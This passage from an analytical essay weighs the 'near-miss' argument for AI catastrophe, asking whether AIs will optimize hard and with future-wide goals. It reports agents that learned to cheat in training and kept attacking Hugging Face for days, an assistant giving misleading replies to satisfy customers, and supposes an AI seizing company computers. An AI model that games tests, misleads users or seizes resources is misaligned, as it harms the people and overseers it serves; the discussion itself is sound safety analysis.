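But their measure compares separate attempts, and an agent can pursue a goal purposefully in each attempt even if the goal changes from one attempt to the next. A taxi driver who takes passengers to a different wrong address each day has high variance, but drives skilfully to each one. An AI that formed a new harmful plan in one run out of a hundred would look incoherent by this measure, but might still carry out the plan competently.

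The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers don't think that what the tasks rewarded differed significantly from what people wanted. They say they would worry more about tasks where the two do differ, as in the near-miss argument, because the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. The kettle assistant is rewarded for satisfying customers, and a more capable assistant would get better at satisfying them, so its misleading replies would become more consistent. Agents that had learned to cheat in training likewise kept up the attack on Hugging Face for days.

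*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* makes a broader objection to this kind of evidence. It argues that the systems to worry about can secretly plot to change the real world, and would do so over the "tiniest of differences" in values. If the models in the experiments aren't systems of that sort, their muddled failures don't show that such systems would be safe. But the same reasoning would make current models' bad behaviour poor evidence of danger, so pessimists who accept it would also have to stop using some of their favourite examples as evidence.

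### Searching hard and searching widely

The premise Hard optimization combines how hard an AI searches with how much of the future its goals cover, but these can vary independently. People plainly want AI systems that search hard, since an agent that gives up easily is not much use on a difficult job. It is much less clear that they want systems with preferences about the whole future. The agents that attacked Hugging Face searched with extraordinary persistence, but they seem to have wanted only to pass a test and help their peers.

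An AI that searches hard for ways to achieve a narrow goal can still do a lot of harm, because power is useful for narrow goals too. But the harm needn't make the whole future worthless. If the kettle assistant seized the company's computers to protect its sales figures for the year, it would have no obvious reason to reshape the galaxies the year after. Anyone defending the near-miss argument's conclusion has to explain where a wider goal would come from. It might be an accidental drive of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe, or a person might deliberately ask an AI to create the best possible future.

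The inconsistency of current models probably won't prevent hard optimization for long. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question divided the variance by about the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. They point out that averaging has limited use for agents acting in the world, which usually can't go back and try again, but they expect other methods of correcting errors to help. Companies have a strong incentive to look for such methods, because customers want agents that can finish long jobs. If they succeed, random mistakes will become rarer, but any consistent error in the agent's goal will remain.

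Designs that deliberately limit optimization, such as quantilizers, would be better protection if developers learned to train them. The claim that AIs will optimize hard is therefore best understood as a forecast about which systems people will choose to build, not as a consequence of intelligence. The forecast looks weak for assistants that follow instructions on limited tasks, but stronger for a superintelligence that someone trusts with open-ended aims. Carlsmith stops being optimistic at about the same point. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain an AI smarter than people, and he wants less advanced systems to help find another way to build superintelligence before anyone has to take that risk.
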